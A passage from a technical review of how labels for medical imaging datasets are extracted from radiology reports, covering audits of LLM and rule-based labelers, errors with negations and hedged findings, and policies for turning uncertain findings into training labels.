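Disagreement alone doesn't show which labeler is wrong, so a radiology fellow compared a sample of disputed labels with the reports, and a board-certified radiologist finalized the decisions. The sample contained 100 disputes about lymphadenopathy and 100 about the other findings, each split evenly between the two directions of disagreement. For the other findings, the report supported GPT-5.4 in 72 cases, the released label in 25 and both in three. For lymphadenopathy, it supported GPT-5.4 in 91 of the 99 clear cases. Yamagishi and colleagues don't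 mention hiding the labels' sources from the reviewers, so expectations may have influenced some close decisions.

If these proportions hold across the dataset, nearly one in five released lymphadenopathy labels contradicts its report, compared with about one in 50 for the other findings. Both estimates exclude any errors the two labelers share. For the other findings, replacing every disputed label with GPT-5.4's answer would introduce about one new error for every three it fixed.

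### A vote among three models

For the random-sample part of the audit, the radiologists labeled all 18 findings in 100 reports, again from the text alone. Yamagishi and colleagues used these 1,800 reference labels to test GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and a majority vote of the three. All three models received the same prompt.

| Source of labels | Average F1 (95% interval) | Average kappa | Accuracy |
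|---|---|---|---|
| Released CT-RATE labels | 0.938 (0.898–0.978) | 0.923 | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.951 (0.916–0.986) | 0.940 | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.946 (0.912–0.979) | 0.934 | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.945 (0.917–0.972) | 0.931 | 97.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.960 (0.936–0.984) | 0.951 | 98.6% |

The vote ranked first, and it was the only language-model method for which Yamagishi and colleagues report a kappa above 0.80 on every finding. GPT-5.4 exceeded 0.80 on 17 of the 18 findings. But the intervals overlap too much to rank the methods reliably from 100 reports.

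The accuracy column also shows that the vote helped only slightly. GPT-5.4 made about 29 errors in 1,800 labels, and the vote made about 25. If the three models had erred independently at their measured rates, the vote would have left about two errors. At least two models must therefore share most of the remaining errors, and voting corrects occasional errors by one model, not misunderstandings that the models share. Some reports may be ambiguous, the shared prompt may define a finding poorly, and any error in the radiologists' own labels would count against all three models.

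### Why small lymph nodes split the labelers

Radiologists often mention small lymph nodes that are not a sign of disease. Yamagishi and colleagues found that some reports with a positive released label mentioned only small or millimeter-sized nodes, which GPT-5.4 had not counted as lymphadenopathy. In these cases, it appears that any mention of lymph nodes was enough for a positive released label, while GPT-5.4 counted only abnormally enlarged nodes.

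Other reports gave a measurement without saying whether the node was enlarged, so a labeler had to know what size counts as abnormal. Others used the abbreviation "LAP" for lymphadenopathy or contained a negation. The reviewers also sided with GPT-5.4 in 47 of 50 cases where only the model had marked the finding present, so the released labels contained false negatives as well as false positives. Yamagishi and colleagues recommend explicit criteria that distinguish a mention of lymph nodes from clinically significant enlargement.

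An unclear definition can do more harm than an occasional misreading. A CT scan shows the small nodes that the report mentions, so a network trained on the released labels could learn to classify small nodes as lymphadenopathy. More data wouldn't correct this error, because it would be systematic. Yamagishi and colleagues leave the effect on trained models to future work.

Better definitions in the prompt can raise agreement considerably. In *Ran Score*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had six thoracic radiologists independently label 21 findings in 300 chest X-ray reports, and took the answer that at least four gave. They excluded uncertain cases. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B then labeled the same reports. Where it fell short, radiologists studied its errors and revised the prompt by adding synonyms, clarifying vague descriptions and giving examples of what did and did not count. They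 repeated this until every finding reached at least 90% accuracy.

The average F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.956, and the final prompt beat CheXbert, the trained classifier from 2020, by 15.7 points on the labels they shared. These figures are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues measured them on the same 300 reports they had used to refine the prompt. They also report good results on 150 separate reports from Chinese hospitals.

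The same study shows how differently models can interpret a vague label. With the refined prompt, the four models other than the much older GPT-3.5 were 98% to 100% accurate on pneumothorax and all 99% accurate on fracture. On "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widened outline of the heart and the center of the chest, their accuracy ranged from 82% to 98%. Unlike a pneumothorax, which is either present or absent, widening is a matter of degree. High accuracy is easier to reach on rare findings, so differences in how common the findings are may partly explain the gap between them, but they don't explain a 16-point gap between models given the same reports.

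### Public X-ray labels that contradict their own reports

A labeler can misread a plain sentence even when the labels are clearly defined. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found many such errors in MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert collection, two of the most widely used sources of chest X-rays. The labels came from the rule-based CheXpert labeler of 2019, so the results describe an older generation of tools, not today's language models.

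Rafferty and Rajan chose 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. Two board-certified radiologists judged the images, and at least one of them rejected the label for 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images. Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports behind the disputed labels. In most cases the labeler had misread the report, which supported the radiologist's correction and contradicted the label for 61 of the 71 MIMIC-CXR images (82% to 86%, because the paper's detailed counts add up to 74 rather than 71) and 64 of the 70 CheXpert images (91%).

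One MIMIC-CXR report reads "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but its label was pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan found that corrections to "no finding" were especially common among the cases where the report was consistent with the radiologists' reading, which suggests that the labeler often missed a negation. They also suspect that it applied the "lung cancer" label too broadly, such as to treated tumors and noncancerous masses. The CheXpert labeler's original category is the broader "lung lesion", so renaming it "lung cancer" may explain part of this problem.

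These shares are not error rates for the two collections, because the sample contained equal numbers of common and rare labels, and Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports only where a radiologist had already objected. If a label matched the image but not the report, they would have missed the mismatch.

### How a negation gets lost

The pneumonia example is an error of scope, the part of a sentence to which a negation applies. In "no consolidation to suggest pneumonia", the "no" belongs grammatically to "consolidation", but the sentence also gives no support for pneumonia. A program that applies the negation only to the first noun will treat pneumonia as present.

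*PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples from liver CT reports. The rule-based program NegBio marked liver cancer as present in a sentence that began "No obvious hypervascular nodule" and continued "nor HCC" (the most common kind of liver cancer). It also missed the negation in "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis of liver." NegBio works by parsing sentences, so it also did poorly on the short fragments that radiologists often write, such as "No liver cirrhosis."

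Abbreviations can make it unclear whether a finding is negated. "R/O" stands for "rule out", and Lin and colleagues' radiologists labeled metastasis as absent in a report that said "R/O metastasis in the anterior abdominal wall." NegBio labeled it as present. But "R/O" can also introduce a question for the examination to answer. One of the MIMIC-CXR reports that Rafferty and Rajan reproduce has "r/o infection" in the section where the referring doctor gives the reason for the X-ray. If radiologists at a hospital write "R/O metastasis" when they suspect one, NegBio's label would be right under Lin and colleagues' rule, which counts suspicious findings as positive. The correct label therefore depends on local usage and the section of the report. The CT-RATE prompt avoided part of the problem by excluding the section that gives the reason for the scan.

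There is little evidence on double negatives other than hedges such as "cannot be excluded". Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, report that the small model GPT-4o-mini answered 31.6% of questions correctly when the right answer was "no", and that double negatives were a particular problem. But they tested the model's knowledge of medical guidelines, not its ability to extract labels from text.

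A pipeline can also lose a negation after the language model has identified it correctly. Many medical databases store findings as codes from a standard vocabulary, so a second program must match each phrase to a code. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a diagnostic system in which a language model first sorts a patient's symptoms into those present and those denied. A matching program then looks for each symptom in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of symptoms and abnormalities. If it finds no literal match, it uses a text-comparison model to find an entry with a similar meaning.

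Singh found 26 cases in which this step turned a denied symptom into a present one. Denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became hemoptysis, denied pain became "pain insensitivity" (the inability to feel pain), and an unremarkable family history became hereditary fructose intolerance. Phrases about the same subject tend to count as similar even when one negates the other, which probably explains many of these matches. The cases came from tests on 750 published case reports, but Singh doesn't say how many denied symptoms the program processed, so the error rate is unknown. A safer design would match only the name of the symptom and keep "denied" in a separate field. An audit would also need to check the stored codes, because the language model's output could look correct in these cases.

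### Whether language models have solved negation

In the most direct comparison of language models with rules, GPT-4o scored about the same on absent conditions as NegEx, a rule-based program from 2001. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, tested both on a public set of clinical notes in which experts had marked each medical condition as present, absent, possible or one of three other states. GPT-4o scored 0.891 on absent conditions and NegEx scored 0.897. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model that they had trained on the same kind of notes, scored 0.975.

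The tie overstates NegEx's performance because its score excludes the roughly 24% of the 2,594 negated conditions for which it had no matching output. GPT-4o processed notes with altered names and medical terms, because the dataset's license prohibits sending the originals to cloud services. Kocaman and colleagues work for a company that sells competing software, including the kind of specialized model that did best. Still, a small model's score of 0.975 suggests that most negations in these notes are not inherently difficult and that a general-purpose model may need task-specific training or a better prompt.

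The language model had a clearer advantage in Lin and colleagues' liver study. On 325 reports, GPT-4, a model from 2023, had an average F1 of 0.887 across seven findings, against 0.766 for NegBio. The difference was greatest for metastasis (0.738 against 0.275), but NegBio was slightly better on signs of previous treatment. These scores combine missed negations with all other errors, including those caused by unfamiliar synonyms. Lin and colleagues also looked separately at reports that named a finding but whose correct label was negative. Their own small model, trained on 32 labeled reports, handled these better than GPT-4 or NegBio, although there were few such cases.

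Negation was a major weakness of the rule-based tools behind the public X-ray labels. It is probably no longer the main source of error for recent language models, at least for yes-or-no labels. The best evidence is indirect. Radiologists often state that there is no pleural effusion, so a labeler that regularly missed negations would do badly on this finding. In the CT-RATE audit, GPT-5.4 and the released labels disagreed on it in only 0.8% of reports, compared with 20.6% for lymphadenopathy. The two labelers could agree this often despite frequent negation errors only if they made those errors in the same reports.

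Yes-or-no labels also hide some errors. If the labeler overlooks "no pleural effusion" and treats the finding as unmentioned, the label is still correctly 0. Measured performance can be much worse when a labeler has to separate denied findings from unmentioned ones, as it was for GPT-4o in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

### Reading more into the text than it says

Language models can also label a finding as present when the text only makes it plausible. If a radiology report mentions "opacity at the left base" and a history of fever, a model might answer "pneumonia" even if the radiologist never suggested it. A keyword search would not make this mistake, because the word "pneumonia" doesn't appear in the report.

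Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, examined errors of this kind in biomedical research papers. Their pipeline used two small language models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, to label passages with biological processes from a list of more than 29,000 concepts. In a random sample of 20 passages, human annotators had assigned 37 concepts. The pipeline had added 104 that were not among them, and Liu and colleagues sorted these by cause:

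| Reason for the extra label | Number | Share of 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but missing from the human labels | 18 | 17.3% |
| Over-generalizing from the context | 31 | 29.8% |
| Inferring more than the evidence supports | 28 | 26.9% |
| Reacting to a particular word | 11 | 10.6% |
| Choosing a concept at the wrong level of detail | 11 | 10.6% |
| Shifting the meaning of the concept | 5 | 4.8% |

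Over-generalization and unsupported inference together account for 59 of the 86 real errors, or 69%. Typically, the models turned a partial clue or an outcome into a claim about a broader process. The 18 correct additions show that the reference labels have errors too. An audit that trusted the human annotations completely would have counted all 18 as model errors.

These proportions probably don't carry over to radiology reports. Liu and colleagues wanted concepts that a passage merely implies, so their prompts encouraged inference. One prompt gave high pressure in the lungs' blood vessels as grounds for labeling a narrowing of those vessels. The list of concepts also made a large difference. On all 500 passages tested with these biological processes, 20% of the pipeline's final labels matched the human ones, compared with 71% when it labeled human symptoms and abnormalities in another set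 of texts.

The CT-RATE prompt contained the opposite instruction, and over-inference seems to have been rare. On the 100 reports that radiologists had labeled, GPT-5.4's average specificity was 98.8%, so it seldom reported a finding that the radiologists did not see in the text. Yamagishi and colleagues didn't test the prompt without this instruction, so it isn't clear how much of this result is due to the wording and how much to the newer model or the simpler task.

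A model can also record a symptom as denied when the text doesn't deny it. In one of Singh's cases, about a woman with the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, the language model listed seven symptoms as denied, but the case report had explicitly ruled out only palpitations. The other six, including cough, fever and weight loss, counted as evidence against sarcoidosis and gave the correct diagnosis a negative score, which turned positive once a researcher removed the false denials. The same mistake would not change a dataset that stores both denied and unmentioned findings as 0. In a dataset that keeps the two apart, like the Munich dataset of Drexel and colleagues, it would turn a missing label into a definite 0.

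## Hedged findings: what labelers miss and what training does with them

Radiologists often write that a finding is "possible" or "likely" instead of calling it present or absent. A labeler has to notice the hedge, and the developers then have to decide what label value to give the finding when they train the downstream model. The CT-RATE audit tested neither step, because its prompt told GPT-5.4 to code hedged findings as present.

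The choice of how to label hedged findings matters more for some findings than for others. In the CheXpert collection, Irvin and colleagues counted 4,576 studies with a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 with an uncertain one, so treating hedges as positive more than quadruples the number of pneumonia cases. For fracture, it increases the number of cases by only 7%, from 7,270 to 7,754.

### What a hedge can mean

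Some hedges express doubt about what the patient has. The same shadow on a chest X-ray may fit an infection, fluid or a partly collapsed lung, and a small amount of fluid may be too faint to see. Others express doubt about where to draw the line between normal and abnormal. Most of the uncertain labels for an enlarged heart in CheXpert came from borderline descriptions such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", where the radiologist could see the heart clearly.

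Other hedges concern what the referring doctor should do next. Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, studied unexpected abnormalities on scans ordered for another reason. One of their examples is a tiny lung nodule with the advice "follow-up if high risk". The nodule is certainly there, and "high risk" refers to the patient's risk of cancer.

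Hedging also depends on who is writing and where. Kreutzer and colleagues found fewer hedges in their German reports than they expected from earlier studies. They point to personal preference, experience and hospital policy, and suggest that fear of malpractice suits may make hedging more common in the United States. Some hedges may be little more than habit. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" (partial lung collapse) usually mean that it is the most likely explanation.

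The theory section implies that these motives for hedging should affect an image model differently. If radiologists hedge mainly on faint pneumonias, relabeling every hedged finding as negative (0) creates a systematic error, and the network can learn that faint pneumonia is normal. If one cautious radiologist hedges on everything, and a work schedule determines which X-rays that radiologist reads, the same relabeling removes positive labels more or less at random. An "uncertain" label doesn't show why the radiologist hedged.

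### What probability readers attach to a hedge

Researchers have tried to assign numbers to hedges by asking doctors what the phrases mean. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2000 and 2019 that found radiologists interpreted the same phrases very differently.

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, because one person may use a phrase for a range, such as 80% to 100%, and different people may use it for different ranges. They fitted a curve to each phrase in a survey of radiologists. As a simple illustration, they suggest that "maybe" could follow a Beta(2, 2) curve, which peaks at 50% and falls away on both sides. Under that curve, "maybe" means a probability between 25% and 75% about two times in three.

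Readers seem to agree better on which of two phrases is stronger, and Rabaey and colleagues used such comparisons to rank phrases. They used Lunguage, a set of 1,473 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR in which 2,066 of 14,049 findings are marked "tentative". A language model picked out the words that expressed doubt about each finding, and 42 phrases appeared at least ten times. The most common was "or" (373 times), followed by "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71).

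Four language models (Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma) then compared the phrases two at a time. Each time, a model was given two sentences with the names of the findings blanked out, and chose the one that made its finding sound more certain. Each model compared every pair of phrases ten times, in different sentences, for a total of 34,440 judgments. Rabaey and colleagues then ranked the phrases with TrueSkill, a system that rates game players from their wins and losses. "Most likely" ranked highest and "less likely" lowest.

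Six doctors judged 50 of the pairs. On average they agreed with the ranking 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement ranged from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for a specialist in internal medicine. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of the phrases, but some doctors would reverse many pairs.

To turn ratings into probabilities, Rabaey and colleagues needed two fixed points. Two radiologists read ten example sentences for each of the two extreme phrases and estimated how likely the finding was. Their averages were 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely". An S-shaped curve through those points gives the probability for any rating μ:

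*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89)))

A phrase with a rating of 30, for example, gets a probability of 0.61. The models also rated each of the 2,066 tentative sentences against the ranking, because context can change what a phrase means. These probabilities averaged 0.459. For pneumonia they ranged from 0.10 to 0.87, so any rule that gives every hedge the same value ignores large differences in probability.

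In this dataset, hedges also matter most for pneumonia. Radiologists hedged 214 of 439 mentions, firmly denied pneumonia in 193 and firmly reported it in only 32. For pneumothorax, they hedged 11 of 908 mentions.

### Finding the hedge and what it applies to

A hedge, like a negation, can apply to only part of a sentence. One MIMIC-CXR report describes an opacity that "may reflect asymmetric pulmonary edema or an infectious process, less likely atelectasis". The opacity is certain, edema and infection are possible, and atelectasis is less likely than either. A labeler that marks the whole sentence as uncertain gets the opacity wrong, and one that uses a single code for all hedges loses the difference in likelihood between edema and atelectasis. Gemini often made mistakes when it extracted more than one phrase for a finding, so Rabaey and colleagues reviewed all 568 such cases by hand.

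The rule-based CheXpert labeler also performed worst on hedges. Its average F1 across findings was 0.948 for detecting that a report mentioned a finding, 0.899 for detecting a denial and 0.770 for detecting uncertainty. For lung opacity, the uncertainty F1 was only 0.286.

Newer text classifiers have trouble with hedges too. Park and colleagues trained several on reports from the University of Washington to sort incidental findings by whether they need follow-up. The two they examined closely, ModernBERT and a medical version of it, made errors on phrases such as "likely benign" and "probably cystic", and the medical version often rated findings that needed follow-up as low-risk. In "likely benign nodule", the hedge applies to "benign", and the nodule is not in doubt. A classifier that relies mainly on the word "benign" will miss the remaining doubt, which may be the reason for a second scan.

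The large language models did better but made the same kind of mistake. On findings that needed follow-up, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 of 0.73 when the prompt also stated which organ each finding was in, compared with 0.63 for the best trained classifier. There were only 29 such findings, so the difference is uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B still rated three of them as low-risk. Park and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to reassuring words and too little to the qualifications around them.

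Developers also disagree about what counts as a hedge. The prompt that Kreutzer and colleagues gave GPT-4o listed "most likely" as a sign of uncertainty, along with "cannot be ruled out". Jiang and colleagues found the usual categories too coarse for the degrees of certainty in real reports, so their radiologists used five: confidently present, likely present, neutral, likely absent and confidently absent. For their test set, they merged "likely present" into the positive class and "likely absent" into the negative one. A report of "most likely pneumonia" would be labeled uncertain in one dataset and positive in the other, even if both labelers applied their definitions correctly.

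### Five ways to convert a hedge

Suppose 100 reports describe a "possible pneumonia", and later scans show that 40 of the patients had it. Developers can treat these reports in five ways:

| Rule | Training value | Effect on the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Count as positive (U-Ones) | 1 | 60 wrong labels |
| Count as negative (U-Zeros) | 0 | 40 wrong labels |
| Drop (U-Ignore) | none | No wrong labels, but fewer difficult cases to learn from |
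| Keep a third class (U-MultiClass) | "uncertain" | The network learns which images lead radiologists to hedge |
| Assign a probability | for example 0.4 | Right on average, if the value matches the true share |

Counting a hedged finding as positive causes fewer wrong labels than counting it as negative only when the finding is present in more than half of such cases. The better choice can therefore differ between phrases, findings and hospitals.

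Using a probability as the label avoids this choice. Suppose 100 X-rays look alike, with 40 labeled 1 and 60 labeled 0. Under the cross-entropy penalty from the first section, their average penalty is −0.4 log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*). Labeling all 100 as 0.4 gives the same penalty, which is lowest when the network outputs *p* = 0.4. But if the X-rays do show which 40 patients have pneumonia, a uniform 0.4 would not train the network to tell them apart, as correct labels would.

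The common hedge "or" causes another problem. When a report suggests "atelectasis or pneumonia", usually one of the two is present. A labeler that counts hedges as positive marks both as present, while one that counts them as negative marks both as absent. Giving each diagnosis a separate probability is better, but still doesn't record that one diagnosis makes the other less likely.

### The CheXpert comparison of 2019

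Irvin and colleagues ran the first well-known comparison of these rules, using labels from their rule-based program. They tested U-Ones, U-Zeros, U-Ignore, U-SelfTrained and U-MultiClass. In U-SelfTrained, they trained a network without the uncertain labels, then replaced each uncertain label with that network's predicted probability and trained again. In U-MultiClass, the network gave separate probabilities for positive, negative and uncertain. At test time, they dropped the uncertain probability and rescaled the other two, so an output of 30% positive, 20% negative and 50% uncertain became 60% positive.

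They compared the policies on a validation set of 200 studies, separate from the 500 test studies. Three radiologists had read the validation images, and their majority view was the reference label. The table gives the AUC for each policy, with the highest value for each finding in bold. Consolidation means that fluid or other material has filled part of the lung, and edema is a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

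| Policy | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Ones | **0.858** | 0.832 | 0.899 | **0.941** | 0.934 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | **0.939** | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | **0.854** | 0.937 | 0.928 | **0.936** |

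The best policy differed by disease, but only two differences were statistically significant. U-Ones beat U-Zeros for atelectasis, and U-MultiClass beat U-Ignore for an enlarged heart. Irvin and colleagues also used these 200 studies to select the best versions of each network during training, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

The wording of the reports may explain the contrast between atelectasis and consolidation. Radiologists often write that findings "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labeler then marks both as uncertain. The radiologists who assigned the reference labels often decided that such images showed atelectasis but not consolidation. U-Ones is therefore often right about atelectasis and wrong about consolidation.

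Dropping the uncertain labels for an enlarged heart removes many borderline cases, leaving the network few to learn from. Ambiguous phrases such as "stable cardiac contours" also led to uncertain labels, and neither 0 nor 1 is a good guess for those.

### Collarbones, elbows and thumbs

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the closest test of the same question with a large language model. They collected X-rays and German reports from Aachen University Hospital for 1,170 collarbones, 3,755 elbows and 1,978 thumbs. The prompt for GPT-4o contained no worked examples but listed typical hedges in English and German. They used about 64% of the cases for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. A hospital in Cologne supplied another 300 test cases for each body part.

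For each joint, the team trained two networks of the same design, an "inclusive" one with uncertain labels counted as positive and an "exclusive" one with them counted as negative. A medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, corrected the test-set labels against the reports. Test labels could not stay uncertain, so the team used follow-up images to settle those cases. Most of the reference labels therefore come from the report text, and the hedged ones come from later examinations.

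GPT-4o's labels were right 98.6% of the time. The two kinds of network performed almost equally well. On the Aachen test sets, the inclusive and exclusive networks had average AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 on collarbones, 0.80 and 0.80 on elbows, and 0.76 and 0.78 on thumbs. No difference for any single finding was statistically significant at either hospital (the lowest *p*-value was 0.41 after correction for multiple comparisons). Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty they detected did not influence the networks' performance.

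### Why the null result shows little

GPT-4o missed many of the hedges. The table compares the number of reports in which a human reader found an uncertain label with the number that GPT-4o detected:

| | Aachen: found by reader | Detected by GPT-4o | Cologne: found by reader | Detected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 9 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| Elbow | 78 | 48 | 49 | 26 |
| Thumb | 38 | 21 | 48 | 40 |

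Overall, GPT-4o detected 147 of 238 hedges, or 62%. Hedges are so rare that missing them in 30 elbow reports has little effect on accuracy across 21,605 labels. The misses also weaken the comparison between the networks. A hedge that GPT-4o overlooked in a training report got the same value in both versions of the data, so the versions differed less than they should have.

Less than 0.6% of the labels for each joint in the training and validation sets were uncertain (42 for collarbones, 492 for elbows and 231 for thumbs), so treating them differently changed very little of the data. Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a difference "may simply reflect limited statistical power", although they call the impact of uncertainty minimal.

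The 0.6% figure makes the test look slightly weaker than it was, because most labels are negatives for findings that nobody suspected. Hedges were more common among fractures. The inclusive elbow network, which counted hedges as positive, learned from 505 fractures, and the exclusive one, which counted them as negative, learned from 379, so a quarter of the inclusive network's positive labels were hedges. For thumbs, the numbers were 269 and 197. The inclusive and exclusive networks had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 for elbow fractures, and 0.70 and 0.71 for thumb fractures. A large effect on AUC is unlikely for these two findings, but the data can't rule out a difference of a few points. The study didn't test the effect of hedges for collarbone fractures, because both networks learned from the same 379 positive labels.

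The scores also varied for other reasons. The two sets of training labels for swelling around the collarbone differed on only one X-ray, yet one network had an AUC of 0.59 and the other 0.70. The Aachen test set had only 12 cases of swelling, and chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to the gap. For the rarer findings, an effect of hedging would have to be larger than this gap to be distinguishable from other variation.

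AUC can also stay the same when a network reports a finding more or less readily, as the theory section explained. On the Cologne elbow X-rays, both networks had an AUC of 0.85 for fracture, but the inclusive one detected 70% of fractures and the exclusive one 86%, with similar specificity. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute such differences to the single threshold they set for each network. A hospital that used these networks would notice the gap, although chance could explain much of it because the test included 56 fractures.

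Chest X-rays are a much harder test of how to treat hedges. If hedges count as positive, they make up a quarter of the positive labels for elbow fracture, but more than three-quarters of those for pneumonia in CheXpert. The results for elbows and thumbs therefore don't show what happens when most of the positive labels are hedges.

### Labels with degrees of confidence

The alternative is to keep the degree of doubt and train on it. In *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) label about 340,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR by converting the hedges in the reports to a seven-level scale, from −3 for definitely absent to 3 for definitely present.

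Their method adapts label smoothing, a common technique that replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme values so that a network doesn't become overconfident. Ordinary smoothing changes every label by the same amount. Here the amount *r* depends on the level *u*:

*r* = 1 − 0.417 |*u*|

For a positive level, the training label is then (1 − *r*) + *r*/2. A moderately confident report has *u* = 1, so *r* is 0.583 and the label is 0.417 + 0.2915, or about 0.71. Negative levels mirror the positive ones. The two steps combine into a straight line, 0.5 + 0.2085*u*, so each level adds about 21 percentage points:

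| Level | Interpretation | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Definitely present | 1.125 |
| 2 | Present, high confidence | 0.917 |
| 1 | Present, moderate confidence | 0.709 |
| 0 | Ambiguous | 0.5 |
| −1 | Absent, moderate confidence | 0.292 |
| −2 | Absent, high confidence | 0.083 |
| −3 | Definitely absent | −0.125 |

The labels at the two ends are not probabilities. With a label of 0.71, the penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.71, whereas with a label of 1.125 it keeps falling as the output approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the network toward greater certainty. Zhang and colleagues intend this to strengthen training on clear cases, but it makes the network's scores harder to interpret as probabilities.

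The resulting model had the highest AUC on 13 of 14 findings in a comparison with nine other systems. Its lead over the best competitor ranged from 0.05 points on a 100-point scale for pneumothorax to 2.1 points for pneumonia. On nodules, it came second by 0.04 points. Radiologists often hedge on pneumonia, so the model's lead there is what one would expect if graded labels help. But its next largest leads were on scoliosis and fracture, and fracture has few uncertain labels in CheXpert.

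The other systems also used different network designs, so the table of results doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their own system one at a time and found that the graded labels contributed most to its average AUC. A more direct test would be to train the same network separately on U-Ones, U-Zeros and graded labels, then compare the three versions on X-rays that experts had read.

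There is also no evidence that the seven levels match true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tried three slopes for the line (0.375, 0.417 and 0.458) and kept the one with the best validation performance. Clinicians advised on the general shape, including that only the definite levels should get labels below 0 or above 1. Neither step shows that a moderately confident report is right 71% of the time. To test that, researchers would have to collect several hundred such reports and use the images or later examinations to count how many of the patients had the disease.

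This is the usual definition of calibration, and Wang and colleagues extend it to phrases. They also analyze radiologists individually and by disease, since one person's "likely" may be right more often than another's, or more often for effusion than for pneumonia. When a radiologist's phrase is overconfident, they recommend replacing it some of the time, for example by changing 30% of that radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe". A single scale for a whole archive can't adjust for these differences between radiologists and diseases.

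The Lunguage probabilities need the same check. Rabaey and colleagues derived them from how two radiologists interpreted the sentences, so the 0.84 for "most likely" describes how confident the writer sounds. The share of patients with that wording in their reports who have the finding could be higher or lower.

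## Comparisons of report labels with independent expert readings

Because a report alone doesn't show whether a "likely" pneumonia is real or what the radiologist left out, researchers ask other radiologists to label the images, then compare those labels with labels taken from the reports. In most of these studies people also extracted the report labels, so misread text plays little part, yet the two sets of labels still often disagree. A labeler could therefore read every report perfectly and still produce many labels that contradict the images.

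### Omissions and thresholds

In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao et al., 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-rays and another group labeled the reports. The image readers found a medical device or foreign object in 186 studies, and the report readers found one in 81. The original radiologists had left out more than half of these objects, but when a report did mention one, the image readers agreed 98% of the time.

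The image readers found an enlarged heart in 121 studies and the report readers in 37, but only 13 studies were on both lists. Omissions from the reports can't explain the 24 studies in which only the report readers found one. Radiologists differ on how large a heart must be before they call it enlarged. Olatunji and colleagues note that one radiologist may mention a borderline heart as a precaution while another ignores it.

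Radiologists leave findings out because they write for the doctor who ordered the scan. Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between report labels and image readings to findings that needed no action, such as changes due to age, signs of ongoing treatment and anything unchanged since the last X-ray. Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, found similar omissions in brain MRI reports. They compared neuroradiologists' labels of the reports with a fresh reading of the images. On 250 scans, the report labels had a sensitivity of 98.7% for detecting abnormal scans. On another 250, sensitivity was 94% for acute strokes but only 69% for bleeding, which included the tiny bleeds common in aging brains.

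A radiologist may leave a finding out of a report because the referring doctor already knows about it. After brain surgery, for example, fluid spaces that were enlarged beforehand may be shrinking as expected, and a radiologist may word the report cautiously to avoid prompting an unnecessary urgent procedure. In other cases the radiologist may not have looked for the finding. Benger and colleagues suspect that a radiologist asked about memory loss concentrates on brain shrinkage and is more likely to overlook something else. A labeler can't distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight, because the finding is absent from the report in both cases.

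Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared labels taken from reports with labels taken from images on the 500 CheXpert test studies. Five radiologists labeled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote set the image label. Another radiologist labeled the impression section of each report. Kappa between the two sets of labels averaged 0.31 if every uncertain report label counted as wrong and 0.43 if every one counted as right. The image readers found an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and 101 of those studies had a negative report label. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that intensive care patients have many X-rays in a row, and that reports often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed.

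The instructions caused some of the disagreement. The report reader marked only the most specific finding, so a report of edema left the broader category "lung opacity" blank, while the image readers judged each category separately. Better definitions would help but take time. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020), four neuroradiologists spent more than six months and looked through over 1,000 reports to settle their categories and rules.

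### Two sets of labels for 650 chest X-rays

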